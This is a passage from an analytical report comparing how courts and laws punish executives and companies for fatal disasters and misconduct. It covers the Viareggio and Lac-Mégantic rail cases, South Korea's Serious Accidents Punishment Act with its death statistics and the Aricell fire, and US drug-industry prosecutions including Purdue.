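The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, quashed the manslaughter convictions because too much time had passed. The judges had first ruled out an aggravating factor, the breach of workplace safety rules, as ANSA's *Viareggio manslaughter convictions quashed* (2021) reported. The remaining charges against Moretti were negligently causing a rail disaster and a fire, according to L'Indipendente's *Strage di Viareggio, confermate le condanne* (2026). The last two rounds of the case concerned only how far mitigating circumstances should shorten the sentences. The defence wanted a reduction of a third, and the Florence court allowed a ninth. The Court of Cassation upheld that decision for Moretti and ten others, including executives and technicians, on 25 June 2026, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Viareggio massacre* (2026) reported, and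 Moretti went to prison.

The courts blamed him for failing to invest in the safety of dangerous freight. In reasons published in September 2026 and quoted in NoiTV's *Strage Viareggio, depositate le motivazioni* (2026), the judges described imprudent choices to limit or exclude investment in an especially dangerous sector. They found that the defendants had the experience to know that this breached their safety duties and raised the risk for the whole rail system. Over the same period, the defendants had maintained or increased protection for passengers. The judges were describing all the defendants together, but added that each had contributed differently and with a different degree of fault.

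This reasoning comes close to aggregate fault, but the court used it to convict people instead of a company. It also treats foreseeability quite differently from the Japanese ruling. The quoted reasons depend on Moretti knowing that underinvestment made dangerous freight more dangerous, whether or not he could have predicted which train would derail at Viareggio. JR West had also improved its service faster than its protection against speeding, so its presidents might well have been convicted under the Italian approach.

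The Italian evidence was stronger in one respect, because executives who protect passengers while withholding money from hazardous freight have chosen between two risks, and a court can ask what they knew when they chose. At JR West, the people raising speeds and the people planning ATS apparently never considered how the two were connected. If that difference is decisive, courts will convict managers who misjudge a danger but acquit those who arrange for nobody to assess it.

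A five-year sentence should deter other executives more than a fine their companies can reimburse, but Moretti did not go to prison until seventeen years after the explosion, and few managers plan that far ahead. He was running the defence company Leonardo-Finmeccanica when the first court convicted him, according to FIRSTonline's *Viareggio massacre*. The final verdict came too late to explain any safety measures that Italy's railways adopted before it, although the long prosecution might have encouraged some.

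### Lac-Mégantic: a pooling rule with no company left to punish

On 6 July 2013 a runaway train carrying crude oil derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. Prosecutors charged three employees of the Montreal, Maine and Atlantic railway, none of them top executives, with criminal negligence causing death: Tom Harding, the train's engineer; Richard Labrie, the traffic controller; and Jean Demaitre, the manager of train operations.

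They were, however, the people closest to the train, so their conduct was easier to connect to the deaths than a decision at head office. None of the three presented a defence, and their lawyers argued only that the prosecution had not proved its case (BNN Bloomberg, 2018). The jury still acquitted all three on 19 January 2018, its ninth day of deliberations (Marin, 2018). Jurors could have convicted Harding of lesser charges concerning dangerous operation of the train, but they did not.

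Less than three weeks later, a second set of cases ended in convictions, according to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Finding of Guilt and Guilty Pleas in Lac-Mégantic Cases* (2018). The railway's Canadian company was convicted under the Fisheries Act of letting oil into a lake and river where fish live, and the judge imposed the maximum fine of C$1 million. Six people, including the railway's president and its vice-president of transportation, pleaded guilty to the safety offence of failing to ensure, after the hand brakes were applied, that there was enough force to hold the train. Five received the maximum fine of C$50,000 each, and Harding received a six-month conditional sentence.

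Section 22.1 of Canada's Criminal Code, which lets courts combine employees' conduct to find an organisation guilty, was ten years old by then and looks well suited to the case. It could not help the prosecution of three individuals, however, because it applies only to organisations. To convict the company, prosecutors would also have needed to prove that senior officers departed markedly from proper care. The president's guilty plea to a regulatory offence about brakes suggests there was something to investigate, though such an offence falls well short of that standard.

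Even convicting the railway over the deaths would have achieved little, because it was bankrupt. A heavier fine would have competed with other claims on whatever it had left, and a court could have done little to reform safety management at a business that had already collapsed. About 25 companies paid a total of C$450 million into a settlement for victims and creditors, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Lac-Mégantic Rail Disaster*.

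The prospect of insolvency also weakens deterrence before a disaster, a problem Coffee called the deterrence trap. The owners of a small railway carrying dangerous cargo cannot lose more than the railway is worth, so even an enormous fine may give them too little reason to pay for better brakes.

The families' proposal in Japan would run into the same obstacle, because a fine capped at net assets cannot take much from a company with no net assets. The proposal suits JR West, which survived its disaster and still employs more than 24,000 people. For a small company in a dangerous business, the law has to make someone else with money pay, such as an insurer or a customer, or threaten the managers with penalties. The president's penalty for the safety offence at Lac-Mégantic was C$50,000.

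## South Korea's law on chief executives and fatal accidents

Under South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since 27 January 2022, a chief executive commits a crime if a worker dies because the company had no proper system for managing safety. The Act covered larger firms two years before most smaller ones, so researchers can compare the two groups. This comparison is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether personal liability changes how executives manage safety.

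*Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) attributes the law to public anger over repeated disasters. In April 2020 a fire in a half-built cold-storage warehouse killed 38 workers, twelve years after a very similar fire had killed 40. The owners and builders received minimal penalties or none, because the dead worked for contractors. In 2021 Korea had 4.31 fatal accidents per 100,000 workers, about three times the rate in western Europe. Parliament modelled the law on Britain's corporate manslaughter Act but added criminal penalties for individuals.

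### What the chief executive has to do

The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) applies to the "responsible managing officer", who is either the person who represents the business and has general authority over it, or someone who runs safety with comparable authority. This officer must set up and operate a safety management system with enough staff and money, stop past accidents from recurring, carry out improvement orders from the authorities, and make sure the company can meet its duties under other safety laws. The duty extends to contractors' workers wherever the company actually controls the site or equipment.

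If a breach leads to a death, the officer faces at least one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000), and a court can impose both. The company faces a fine of up to 5 billion won, unless it took due care to prevent the officer's offence. Its guilt therefore depends on one person's guilt, as under most rules of attribution. But that person's offence is failing to organise the company properly, so prosecutors do not have to find a careless worker or combine several people's mistakes.

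A separate chapter of the law covers deaths of members of the public caused by defects in a product's design or manufacture. The heater company's chief executive could be liable under it if she had never set up a procedure for finding hazards that arise between departments. She would have a good defence if she had set up a sensible procedure and it missed this hazard.

The Act first covered businesses with at least 50 employees and construction projects worth at least 5 billion won. It expanded to about 830,000 smaller workplaces on 27 January 2024, after a bill to postpone the expansion stalled, as Asia Economy's *8.3 Million Jobs at 830,000 Small Businesses at Risk* reported. Businesses with fewer than five employees remain exempt.

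### Comparing covered and uncovered firms

Park, Woo and Lee (*American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, 2026) used this staggered start to evaluate the Act. They applied a difference-in-differences method to national accident statistics for 2017 to 2023, broken down by industry and enterprise size.

The calculation is simple. Suppose injuries at covered firms rise from 5.0 to 5.4 per thousand workers, while injuries at uncovered firms rise from 8.0 to 8.9. The estimated effect of the law is

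(5.4 − 5.0) − (8.9 − 8.0) = −0.5

so the law gets credit for preventing half an injury per thousand workers, even though injuries rose in both groups. This is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

Park and colleagues found no statistically significant national reduction in injuries or deaths. The one improvement they report is in construction, where disease rates fell at covered firms relative to uncovered ones (coefficient −0.067, p < 0.015). They interpret this as an early sign of better prevention, but the evidence for that is weak because many occupational diseases take years to develop. The result could also be due to chance. If a law had no effect, ten independent tests would have about a 14% chance of producing at least one result this strong.

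The lack of a fall in deaths is weak evidence too, because most of the study's flaws would hide a real effect. The study covers only two years of enforcement, when courts had convicted hardly anyone. Parliament passed the Act a year before it took effect, so some large firms probably improved early, and small firms knew the Act would apply to them from 2024.

Subcontracting further complicates the comparison. If a man employed by a ten-person subcontractor dies on a site that a large builder controls, the builder's chief executive can be guilty under the Act, but statistics grouped by employer size place the death in the uncovered group. A workplace's headcount does not settle whether the Act applies, either. In January 2026 the Supreme Court of Korea (2026) rejected a claim that the Act did not apply to a factory because it had fewer than 50 regular workers.

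### What the death counts add

In 2022 the labour ministry began publishing a count of the deaths its inspectors investigate; the figure of 683 for 2021 is unofficial. The table combines figures from Kim's *Fewer workers die at industrial sites* (2024), Financial News' *Deaths from occupational accidents rose by 16 to 605 last year* (2026) and Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026).

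| Year | All deaths | Workplaces with 50 or more employees | Smaller workplaces | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 644 | 256 | 388 | 341 |
| 2023 | 598 | 244 | 354 | 303 |
| 2024 | 589 | 250 | 339 | 276 |
| 2025 | 605 | 254 | 351 | 286 |
| 2026, January to September | 366 | 143 | 223 | 150 |

Deaths at the larger workplaces, which the Act covered throughout, were almost the same in 2025 as in 2022. Deaths at smaller workplaces fell by about a tenth, nearly all of it in 2023, before the Act applied to most of them. These figures might not show an improvement that larger firms made immediately in 2022, and a yearly count near 250 will vary by about 16 through chance. Still, there is no sign in them that the threat of prison made large firms steadily safer.

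The longer trend is no more encouraging, since deaths fell at about the same rate before the law as after it. A broader count given by Kang, based on compensation claims, fell from 1,129 deaths in 2011 to 828 in 2021, or about 3% a year. The ministry's count fell from 683 in 2021 to 605 in 2025, also about 3% a year.

One set of figures is consistent with the Act having worked. In 2025, deaths at workplaces with fewer than five employees, which are mostly exempt, rose by 22 to 174, while deaths at all other workplaces fell by six. But these are small numbers from a single year, so they are weak evidence.

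Many Korean analysts attribute the fall in construction deaths to a slump in building, but the slump probably explains less of the fall than the figures for construction starts suggest. Starts fell by about 24% in 2023 and another 6% in 2024, according to BizHankook's *A Construction Worker Didn’t Come Home Again Today*, while deaths fell by 11% and 9%, so deaths rose relative to starts over the two years. But work on a large building continues for years after it starts, and the number of construction workers fell by only 0.4% and 2.3%. Deaths per 100,000 construction workers dropped from about 16.1 in 2022 to 13.4 in 2024.

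The Act does not clearly explain the rest. In 2023, deaths fell by 45 at construction sites worth less than 5 billion won, which the Act did not yet cover, and rose by seven at the larger sites it did cover. If the slump hit small sites hardest, a difference-in-differences study would understate any benefit of the Act, because deaths at uncovered sites would have fallen more for reasons unrelated to the law.

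### Many convictions, few prison terms

In August 2025 the National Assembly Research Service (NARS) published an assessment by Dongyoung Lee of all 1,252 cases under the Act and announced that the Act's legislative goals "Remain Unfulfilled". Investigators were still working on 917 of the cases, or 73%, according to Asia Economy's *Director Lee*, so at most 27% could have led to charges by then. More than half had taken over six months.

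Courts acquitted 10.7% of defendants, more than three times the usual rate in Korean criminal cases. They suspended 85.7% of prison sentences, compared with 36.5% in criminal cases generally. The average fine was 72.8 million won, or about $55,000. The service's director said deaths had fallen significantly only at workplaces with five to 49 employees, which the Act did not cover for two of its first three years.

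Asia Economy's *86% of CEOs Violating the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Receive Suspended Sentences* reports company fines ranging from 20 million won for a small builder to 2 billion won for the shipbuilding firm Samgang S&C, whose former chief executive also went to prison for two years. By the end of 2024, courts had ruled in 31 cases, with 29 convictions and four prison terms that were not suspended. Construction unions complained that no large builder had yet been punished.

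Convictions have since become much more common, but few lead to prison. The ministry, which can publish details of accidents caused by breaches of the Act, named 37 workplaces in October 2026 after convictions that became final in the first half of the year. Of 39 convicted executives and managers, 36 received suspended sentences and one went straight to prison, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026). Thirty-seven workplaces in six months is about one for every eight fatal accidents, whereas in Britain about one workplace death in fifty leads to a corporate manslaughter prosecution.

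### The Aricell fire

On 24 June 2024 lithium batteries exploded at a factory run by the battery maker Aricell in Hwaseong, south of Seoul, and the fire killed 23 workers, 17 of them Chinese. *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정* (Choi, 2026) recounts the long series of warnings that prosecutors described. Batteries had exploded three times between November 2021 and March 2022, yet Aricell carried out no risk assessment in 2023. Another battery exploded two days before the fire. Staff should have isolated and tested the others made at the same time, but instead moved them to the workshop and stacked them in bulk.

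In September 2025 a district court sentenced the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, and his son, a senior executive, to 15 years each. That was the heaviest sentence since the Act took effect, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean top court finalizes 4-year sentence for battery maker CEO* (2026). In April 2026 an appeals court reduced the father's sentence to four years and the son's to seven. The Supreme Court upheld both on 20 October 2026, along with an 800 million won fine for the company. The case took 28 months, compared with seventeen years for the Viareggio case in Italy.

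The appeals court gave two main reasons for the reductions, according to *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (Jung, 2026). It overturned convictions over emergency exits because the regulations required an exit for each building, not each floor. Most of the victims were found on the second floor, where partitions and a temporary wall stood between them and the way out. The court also took into account compensation settlements with bereaved families.

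The Supreme Court's reasoning may matter more than the sentence, because it set out for the first time who counts as the responsible officer. The officer is whoever has the final say over the company's organisation, staff and budget, regardless of job title. A safety chief can take on the duty only if given comparable authority, and the chief executive stays responsible for anything the safety chief could not decide alone. This makes it harder for a chief executive to avoid liability by appointing a safety officer with no budget.

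### Documents to protect the boss

Within six weeks of the Act's start, safety managers were complaining about "bulletproof documents". Asia Economy's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* reported one as saying that only the paperwork demanded by headquarters had increased. Law firms concentrated on causation, since prosecutors must link the executive's breach to the accident. The managers' complaints are anonymous and early, but companies do have a legal incentive to produce paperwork, because courts cite missing procedures and standards that a company can write without making any machine safer. Of the 29 convictions by the end of 2024, 24 cited a missing procedure for identifying and correcting hazards, and 22 cited missing standards for evaluating safety managers.

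Firms also spent substantial sums on safety. Large builders appointed chief safety officers and created or enlarged safety departments. Jung Jin-woo, a professor of safety engineering quoted by BizHankook, says that both government and companies greatly increased their safety staff and budgets, and considers it a problem that deaths did not fall much. Another professor, Choi Myeong-ki, thinks the new staff and departments exist on paper but do not work properly on building sites. The share of workplaces carrying out risk assessments rose from 33.8% in 2019 to 71.8% in 2023, but this figure counts assessments whether or not anyone acted on them.

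Death counts at Korea's larger workplaces up to 2025 are consistent with the law mostly rewarding paperwork, but also with new safety departments needing several years to change how contractors work. *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024) uses game theory to show that harsher liability for managers may not reduce accidents, and that much depends on how far managers control their workers.

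Aricell also had documents, including rules and a plan for assessing risks. The Supreme Court held that they did not satisfy the Act because they did not specifically address the danger of lithium fires and explosions. The appeals court had found that Aricell lacked standards for evaluating its safety managers, but that nobody had proved this caused the deaths. These rulings should push companies to focus on the hazards themselves, because generic paperwork is now less useful as a defence and prosecutors gain less from showing that it is missing.

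### Inspectors and bigger fines

President Lee Jae Myung's government declared a "war on industrial accidents" in 2025. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'* (2025) reported that deaths in the first nine months of that year rose to 457, from 443 a year earlier, with the sharpest increases at small businesses.

The government tried to make sentences more consistent and fines larger. The justice ministry asked for sentencing guidelines in August 2025 (Asia Economy, *Ministry of Justice Requests Supreme Court to Establish Sentencing Guidelines*), and the Sentencing Commission had begun work on them by July 2026, according to the lawyer Jeong (2026). A safety plan of September 2025 proposed an administrative fine of up to 5% of operating profit for companies where three or more workers die in a year. A company with an operating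 profit of 1 trillion won could be fined up to 50 billion won, ten times the largest fine the Act allows. In October 2026 Lee was still urging faster legislation on industrial accidents, Seoul Shinmun reported.

The ministry also planned closer supervision of 23,000 small workplaces in dangerous industries, regular patrols, 1,000 safety guardians recruited from the private sector, and rewards for people who report hazards. In the first nine months of 2026, deaths fell by 91 (19.9%) to 366, the lowest figure for that period since the series began. This fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Fatal falls dropped by 37.7% and construction deaths by 28.6%. Manufacturing deaths rose by 10.9%, partly because a factory fire in March killed 14 workers.

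The ministry credits stricter inspections and better safety work by employers, though it has an obvious interest in doing so. The timing of the decline fits that explanation better than it fits the Act. Deaths fell by 21.4% at larger workplaces, which had been under the Act for more than four years, and by 18.9% at smaller ones. Inspectors can also see the kind of danger that leads to falls from height when they visit. Kang predicted in 2022 that the Act would save some lives but that Korea would struggle to match European death rates unless the ministry changed how it inspected workplaces. The growing number of convictions may have made employers more willing to listen to inspectors.

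## Medicines: convicting officers and fining companies in the United States

The responsible corporate officer doctrine, which American courts have applied since 1943, is harsher than South Korea's rule. It allows courts to convict executives of food and drug companies without proof that they knew of a violation. Drug companies in the United States have also paid tens of billions of dollars in penalties, and several have paid repeatedly.

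### A mislabelled drug and a warehouse with mice

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 makes it a crime to ship an adulterated or misbranded drug, and the basic offence does not require a guilty mind. Buffalo Pharmacal, a wholesaler, bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and sold them across state lines. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Joseph Dotterweich, over two shipments of misbranded drugs and one of adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts. An appeals court reversed his conviction, reasoning that only the company could be guilty unless it was a sham.

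In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated Dotterweich's conviction. The majority argued that a company can act only through people, so everyone with "a responsible share" in the illegal shipment commits the crime. If only companies could be punished, it reasoned, the penalties might become a licence fee for running a crooked business. In its view, Congress had preferred to put the risk on people who could at least find out about a danger rather than on customers who couldn't. The majority refused to define "a responsible share" and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Murphy dissented because he thought guilt should be personal and nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew of the shipments.

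Unlike Dotterweich, who ran a small firm, John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 its inspectors spent twelve days in the Baltimore warehouse and found mouse droppings beside the food and a hole chewed in a bale of lime jelly. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. He consulted his head of legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore manager was dealing with the problem. Inspectors returned in March and found the warehouse cleaner, but rodents were still contaminating food.

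Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial. He told the jury that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive. The prosecutor answered that Park was responsible for the system: "This system didn't work. It didn't work three times." The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *United States v. Park* (1975). It held that executives in these businesses must look for violations and correct them, but that their main duty is to set up measures that prevent violations. Prosecutors make their case by showing that the defendant had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so. An executive can argue that he was powerless, because the Act doesn't demand what is "objectively impossible". He must produce some evidence of this, and prosecutors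 must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to act. The majority doubted that this defence would have saved Park, because even if no president could watch 874 shops, he could see to basic hygiene in 16 warehouses.

Three justices dissented. Justice Stewart accepted that the Act punishes something like negligence but objected that the trial judge had never told the jury so. In his view, the instructions amounted to telling jurors to convict Park if they concluded he was guilty.

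Suppose the invented heaters were medical devices, and their faults made them adulterated or misbranded. The company would be guilty even though its buyer, programmer and salesman each acted reasonably. The chief executive could be guilty too, because she had the power to make the three departments compare what they knew. A sensible procedure that missed this hazard would be a good defence in South Korea, but under *Park* she might have to show that nobody in her position could have prevented it. In theory, the doctrine therefore suits development spread across many teams better than any other rule for punishing individuals.

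### Thirteen officers since 2000

Prosecutors hardly ever use it that way. According to the law firm Skadden (2018), they rarely brought such cases in the three decades after *Park*. For *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers*, Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim (2022) searched legal databases and government press releases for prosecutions in the drug and device industries since 2000, and found thirteen officers at six companies. Eleven pleaded guilty, and juries convicted the other two.

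| Company | Officers | Alleged misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthes | 4 | Testing bone cement on spinal fractures without approval; two patients died |
| Purdue | 3 | Misleading claims about the safety of OxyContin |
| Indivior | 2 | False claim to a state health programme about children's exposure to its drug |
| Acclarent | 2 | Marketing a sinus device for an unapproved use |
| K-V Pharmaceutical | 1 | Distributing morphine tablets of inconsistent size |
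| A compounding pharmacy | 1 | Selling an unapproved drug |

The misdemeanour carries up to a year in prison. If the defendant meant to defraud or mislead, the offence is a felony and carries up to three years. The four Synthes executives served the longest terms, between five and nine months. Indivior's chief executive, Shaun Thaxter, received six months, a $100,000 fine and a $500,000 forfeiture, although he had approved a letter correcting the false claim (Ropes & Gray, 2020).

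In ten of the thirteen cases, prosecutors alleged that the officer took part in the misconduct or knew about it, although the doctrine requires neither. Only the three Purdue executives were convicted purely because of their positions. Daval and colleagues conclude that prosecutors mostly use the doctrine, which allows a lighter charge, where they could probably have proved intent but chose not to.

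This practice removes much of the doctrine's theoretical advantage, because officers can still protect themselves fairly well by not knowing about violations if prosecutors charge only those who knew. Executives of large companies have had little to fear anyway. Of the sixteen largest drug settlements between 2000 and 2015 that involved violations of the Act, only Purdue's led to an officer's conviction under the doctrine. The search could have missed unpublished cases and private threats of prosecution, so the count may understate the pressure executives feel.

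Many lawyers think prosecutors are right to hold back. Wasserstein and Ellison (2022), in *No Walk in the Park*, accept punishing a company that lacks the staff and procedures to make safe products, but call it "another thing entirely" to prosecute people who were neither involved nor aware. Their objection is reasonable, particularly now that the penalty can be prison rather than a $50 fine. Prosecutors could answer most of it by charging only executives who, like Park, had been warned that their system was failing. They could still charge many officers who took no part in the violation.

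### Purdue's first conviction

Purdue is the hardest case for the view that convicting officers changes a company, because prosecutors convicted its three top executives and then had to prosecute the company again.

Purdue's painkiller OxyContin contains oxycodone, a narcotic about as addictive as morphine. The company learned from focus groups in 1995 that doctors worried about addiction and that whoever sold a less addictive long-lasting painkiller would dominate the market. From 1996 its sales representatives described OxyContin as such a drug. They told some doctors that it caused no "buzz" and could help them "weed out" addicts. Purdue also taught its representatives that oxycodone was hard to extract from the tablets for injection, although its own study had recovered about 68% of the drug from a tablet by a simple method. Annual prescriptions rose from about 300,000 in 1996 to nearly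 six million in 2001.

In May 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to felony misbranding with intent to defraud. Its president, Michael Friedman, its chief legal officer, Howard Udell, and its former medical chief, Paul Goldenheim, pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia put the total payments at $634.5 million in *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007). The company's criminal fine was only $500,000, the legal maximum, and nearly all the rest came from forfeitures and civil payments. Friedman paid $19 million, Udell $8 million and Goldenheim $7.5 million, plus $5,000 each in fines.

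John Brownlee, the chief prosecutor, defended the deal to senators that July. His office had spent more than five years on the case, sent Purdue nearly 600 subpoenas and interviewed almost 300 people, working from a branch with three prosecutors. He did not seek prison for the executives because that would be unusual for first offenders convicted without proof of knowledge. Each received three years' probation and 400 hours of community service. Brownlee expected the convictions to be "a strong warning" to executives at other drug companies (*Statement of John L. Brownlee*, 2007).

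He also mentioned that the company's $600 million equalled 90% of its OxyContin profits during the offence. If all that profit came from the lies, the penalty was too small to deter even if punishment were certain. But Purdue would have sold some OxyContin honestly. If the lies accounted for a third of the profit, the payment was 2.7 times the gain, and

p > (1/3) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.37

so the threat would deter if the chance of punishment exceeded 37%. That is a lot to expect when one case occupies a small office for five years. The calculation also leaves out profits after 2001 from doctors who went on believing what the representatives had told them.

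### The second plea

In November 2020 Purdue Pharma, the affiliate that had kept selling OxyContin, pleaded guilty to three felonies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Global Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations*, the company admitted a conspiracy that ran from May 2007, the month of the first guilty pleas, until at least March 2017. It had marketed opioids to more than 100 doctors and other providers it had good reason to suspect of supplying the illegal trade. It told the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) that it had an effective programme against such diversion, and used those providers' prescriptions to argue for bigger manufacturing quotas. It also admitted paying two doctors to prescribe more of its opioids and paying Practice Fusion, a medical records company, to steer doctors towards them.

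A federal judge in New Jersey sentenced Purdue Pharma on 28 April 2026 to a $3.544 billion fine and a $2 billion forfeiture. Purdue was bankrupt, so these sums mean less than they seem to. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* says the government will credit up to $1.775 billion of the forfeiture for money that goes to state, local and tribal governments, which leaves $225 million. The bankruptcy court will deal with the fine. The sentence cleared the way for a $7.4 billion settlement for people harmed by the opioid epidemic, according to Insurance Journal's *Purdue Pharma Receives $5.5B Sentence, Paving Way for Opioid Settlement* (2026).

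Purdue said it would stop operating on 1 May 2026 and hand nearly all its assets to a new company, Knoa Pharma. Judge Madeline Cox Arleo told victims, "Your government failed you" (Fox Business, *Purdue Pharma sentenced to $5.5B in opioid criminal case*, 2026).

### What the officers' convictions changed

Purdue broke the law again after the 2007 convictions, though they may have changed which laws it broke. The first case was about lies told to doctors about addiction, while the second was mainly about misleading the DEA and selling to doctors whose prescribing looked suspicious. Perhaps the company became more careful about its sales claims and found other ways to keep up its revenue.

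The three officers were also poorly placed to change it. Goldenheim had left in 2004, and Friedman left a few months before sentencing. The Sackler family, which owned the company, remained. The government alleged that five of the Sacklers knew by 2012 that the legitimate market for Purdue's opioids had shrunk but asked executives to win back the lost sales. They then allegedly approved a campaign called "Evolve to Excellence", which sent representatives to doctors already writing 25 times as many OxyContin prescriptions as their peers. Representatives met one doctor, known to patients as "the Candyman", more than 300 times. Coffee had warned that large companies could sacrifice some managers and make the same demands of their replacements. If the allegations are true, the demands at Purdue came from the owners, who ranked above even the president.

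The Sacklers paid $225 million to settle these civil claims, without any court finding them liable. The settlement also covered an allegation that from about 2008 Purdue had moved assets into family companies and trusts so that future creditors could not reach the assets. If true, the transfers would have deliberately exploited the deterrence trap, since owners who expect their company to face a large penalty benefit from taking the money out first. Only the company pleaded guilty in 2020, though the deal left prosecutors free to charge individuals.

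It is harder to tell whether the pleas frightened anyone else. Ropes & Gray (2007) advised drug and device makers to review their compliance policies carefully after the convictions, which suggests that at least the industry's lawyers were paying attention. Daval and colleagues argue that drug companies have broken the law so often, and so seriously, that the threat cannot be deterring them enough. That is plausible, but we cannot tell from a count of known offences how many more there would have been without the threat. None of the Purdue executives went to prison, so the case provides little evidence about the effect of imprisoning officers.

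### Penalties as a share of sales

Purdue did an unusual amount of damage, but breaking the law was common among large drug companies. Arnold, Stewart and Beck (2020) collected state and federal settlements by 26 of the largest from 2003 to 2016. Twenty-two had paid penalties, totalling $33 billion adjusted for inflation, most often for overcharging, off-label marketing (promoting a drug for a use the FDA has not approved) and kickbacks. All but one of the penalised companies had engaged in illegal activity for four years or more.

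GlaxoSmithKline paid the most, nearly $10 billion across 27 penalties, including $3 billion in 2012 for promoting several drugs unlawfully and failing to report safety data and prices properly. Pfizer came second with almost $3 billion, according to Buntz (2020). Most of that came from a $2.3 billion settlement in 2009 over the off-label promotion of four drugs. The settlement was a record for healthcare fraud but equal to less than three weeks of Pfizer's sales, as *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* notes.

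A company's total sales are a poor measure of what it gains by breaking the law, so it is better to compare penalties with sales of the drug concerned. Liu, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturer Kickback Resolutions and Associated Financial Penalties, 2000-2025*, identified 64 cases in which drug makers settled allegations of paying kickbacks. The penalties came to 2.2% of American sales of the drugs during the alleged violations. STAT News (2026) put total penalties at nearly $10.25 billion for the 46 cases with complete data.

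Even sales of the drug are not the gain, because patients would have bought most of it without kickbacks. Suppose an extra dollar of sales brings 80 cents of profit. A company that expects to lose 2.2% of sales still gains if kickbacks raise its sales by more than

0.022 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 2.8%

of the total, ignoring what the kickbacks cost. If it expects to be caught only half the time, an increase of 1.4% is enough. Kickbacks that didn't raise sales by that much would hardly be worth the trouble, so penalties of this size probably fail the basic test of deterrence. The figure is rough. Liu and colleagues assumed that each company paid kickbacks throughout the period alleged, which may make the penalties look too small. But where a settlement covered several offences and did not separate them, they counted the whole sum, which makes the penalties look too large.

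Raising a fine does little if the fine is still trivial. In Sweden, the drug industry's own disciplinary bodies raised their standard fine for misleading advertisements from €1,100 in 1994 to between €4,500 and €15,800. The number of rulings against companies did not fall, according to *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden*. Fines over antidepressant advertisements from 1994 to 2003 amounted to 0.009% of spending on the drugs.

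### Promises to reform

American settlements often come with a corporate integrity agreement, in which a company promises the health department's inspector general that it will improve its compliance programme. The agreement usually lasts five years and requires regular reports. Nearly half of the 64 kickback settlements included one. A fine leaves the company to work out how to control its staff. In theory, the agreement addresses this weakness by requiring particular controls and letting outsiders check them.

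Pfizer had already signed three corporate integrity agreements when it signed another in 2009. Purdue's five-year agreement began in 2007, and the conspiracy it admitted covered the whole term. The company had a programme against diversion and described it to the DEA, but kept selling to doctors it had reason to suspect. Arlen and Kraakman worry that companies will buy the kind of compliance they can show to an official, and Purdue is a clear example.

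Two bad cases don't prove that the agreements fail in general. Officials impose them on companies they have just accused of breaking the law, so we would expect those companies to offend more often than others even if the agreements helped. Liu and colleagues found that eleven companies settled kickback allegations more than once, including Novartis, which did so four times. But they did not test whether companies under agreements behaved better than similar companies without them. A fair test would track a drug's off-label prescriptions before and after its maker signed an agreement, and compare them with prescriptions for rival drugs whose makers had not.

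The case for improvement rests partly on a fall in penalties. An analysis by Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that federal penalties against drug companies fell from $8.7 billion in 2012–2013 to $2.4 billion in 2014–2015, and criminal penalties fell from $2.7 billion to $44 million (Fortune, 2016). The timing roughly fits deterrence. In the kickback cases, the median gap between the alleged misconduct and the settlement was 3.8 years, so settlements in 2014 and 2015 would mostly concern behaviour after the Purdue convictions and Pfizer's record settlement.

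However, penalties also fall when prosecutors bring fewer cases, and GlaxoSmithKline's settlement alone made up about a third of the earlier total. Public Citizen did not see the drop as a sign of reform and called for larger penalties and possible prison sentences. Large cases have continued since. Public Citizen lists $900 million from Biogen in 2022 over alleged payments to doctors, and about $1.5 billion in criminal fines and penalties against the opioid maker Endo in 2024.

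Differences between companies are more encouraging. Four of the 26 companies that Arnold and colleagues studied paid no penalties, and another four paid less than $80 million each. These companies may have had good compliance programmes or escaped detection. Arnold told The Medical Republic, in *Most big pharma firms broke law in last decade*, that "Big Pharma is not a monolith" and that honesty and misconduct come from a company's leaders. If he is right, large companies can sell medicines under the same laws without serious trouble, and a penalty that changes who leads a company may prevent more misconduct than one that only costs shareholders money.

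### Wrongs people choose and faults that build up

Nearly all these penalties were for deliberate decisions. In March 2001, Purdue staff who had reviewed evidence of withdrawal symptoms chose not to write it up because it might "add to the current negative press". A larger penalty or a greater chance of detection could change a decision like that.

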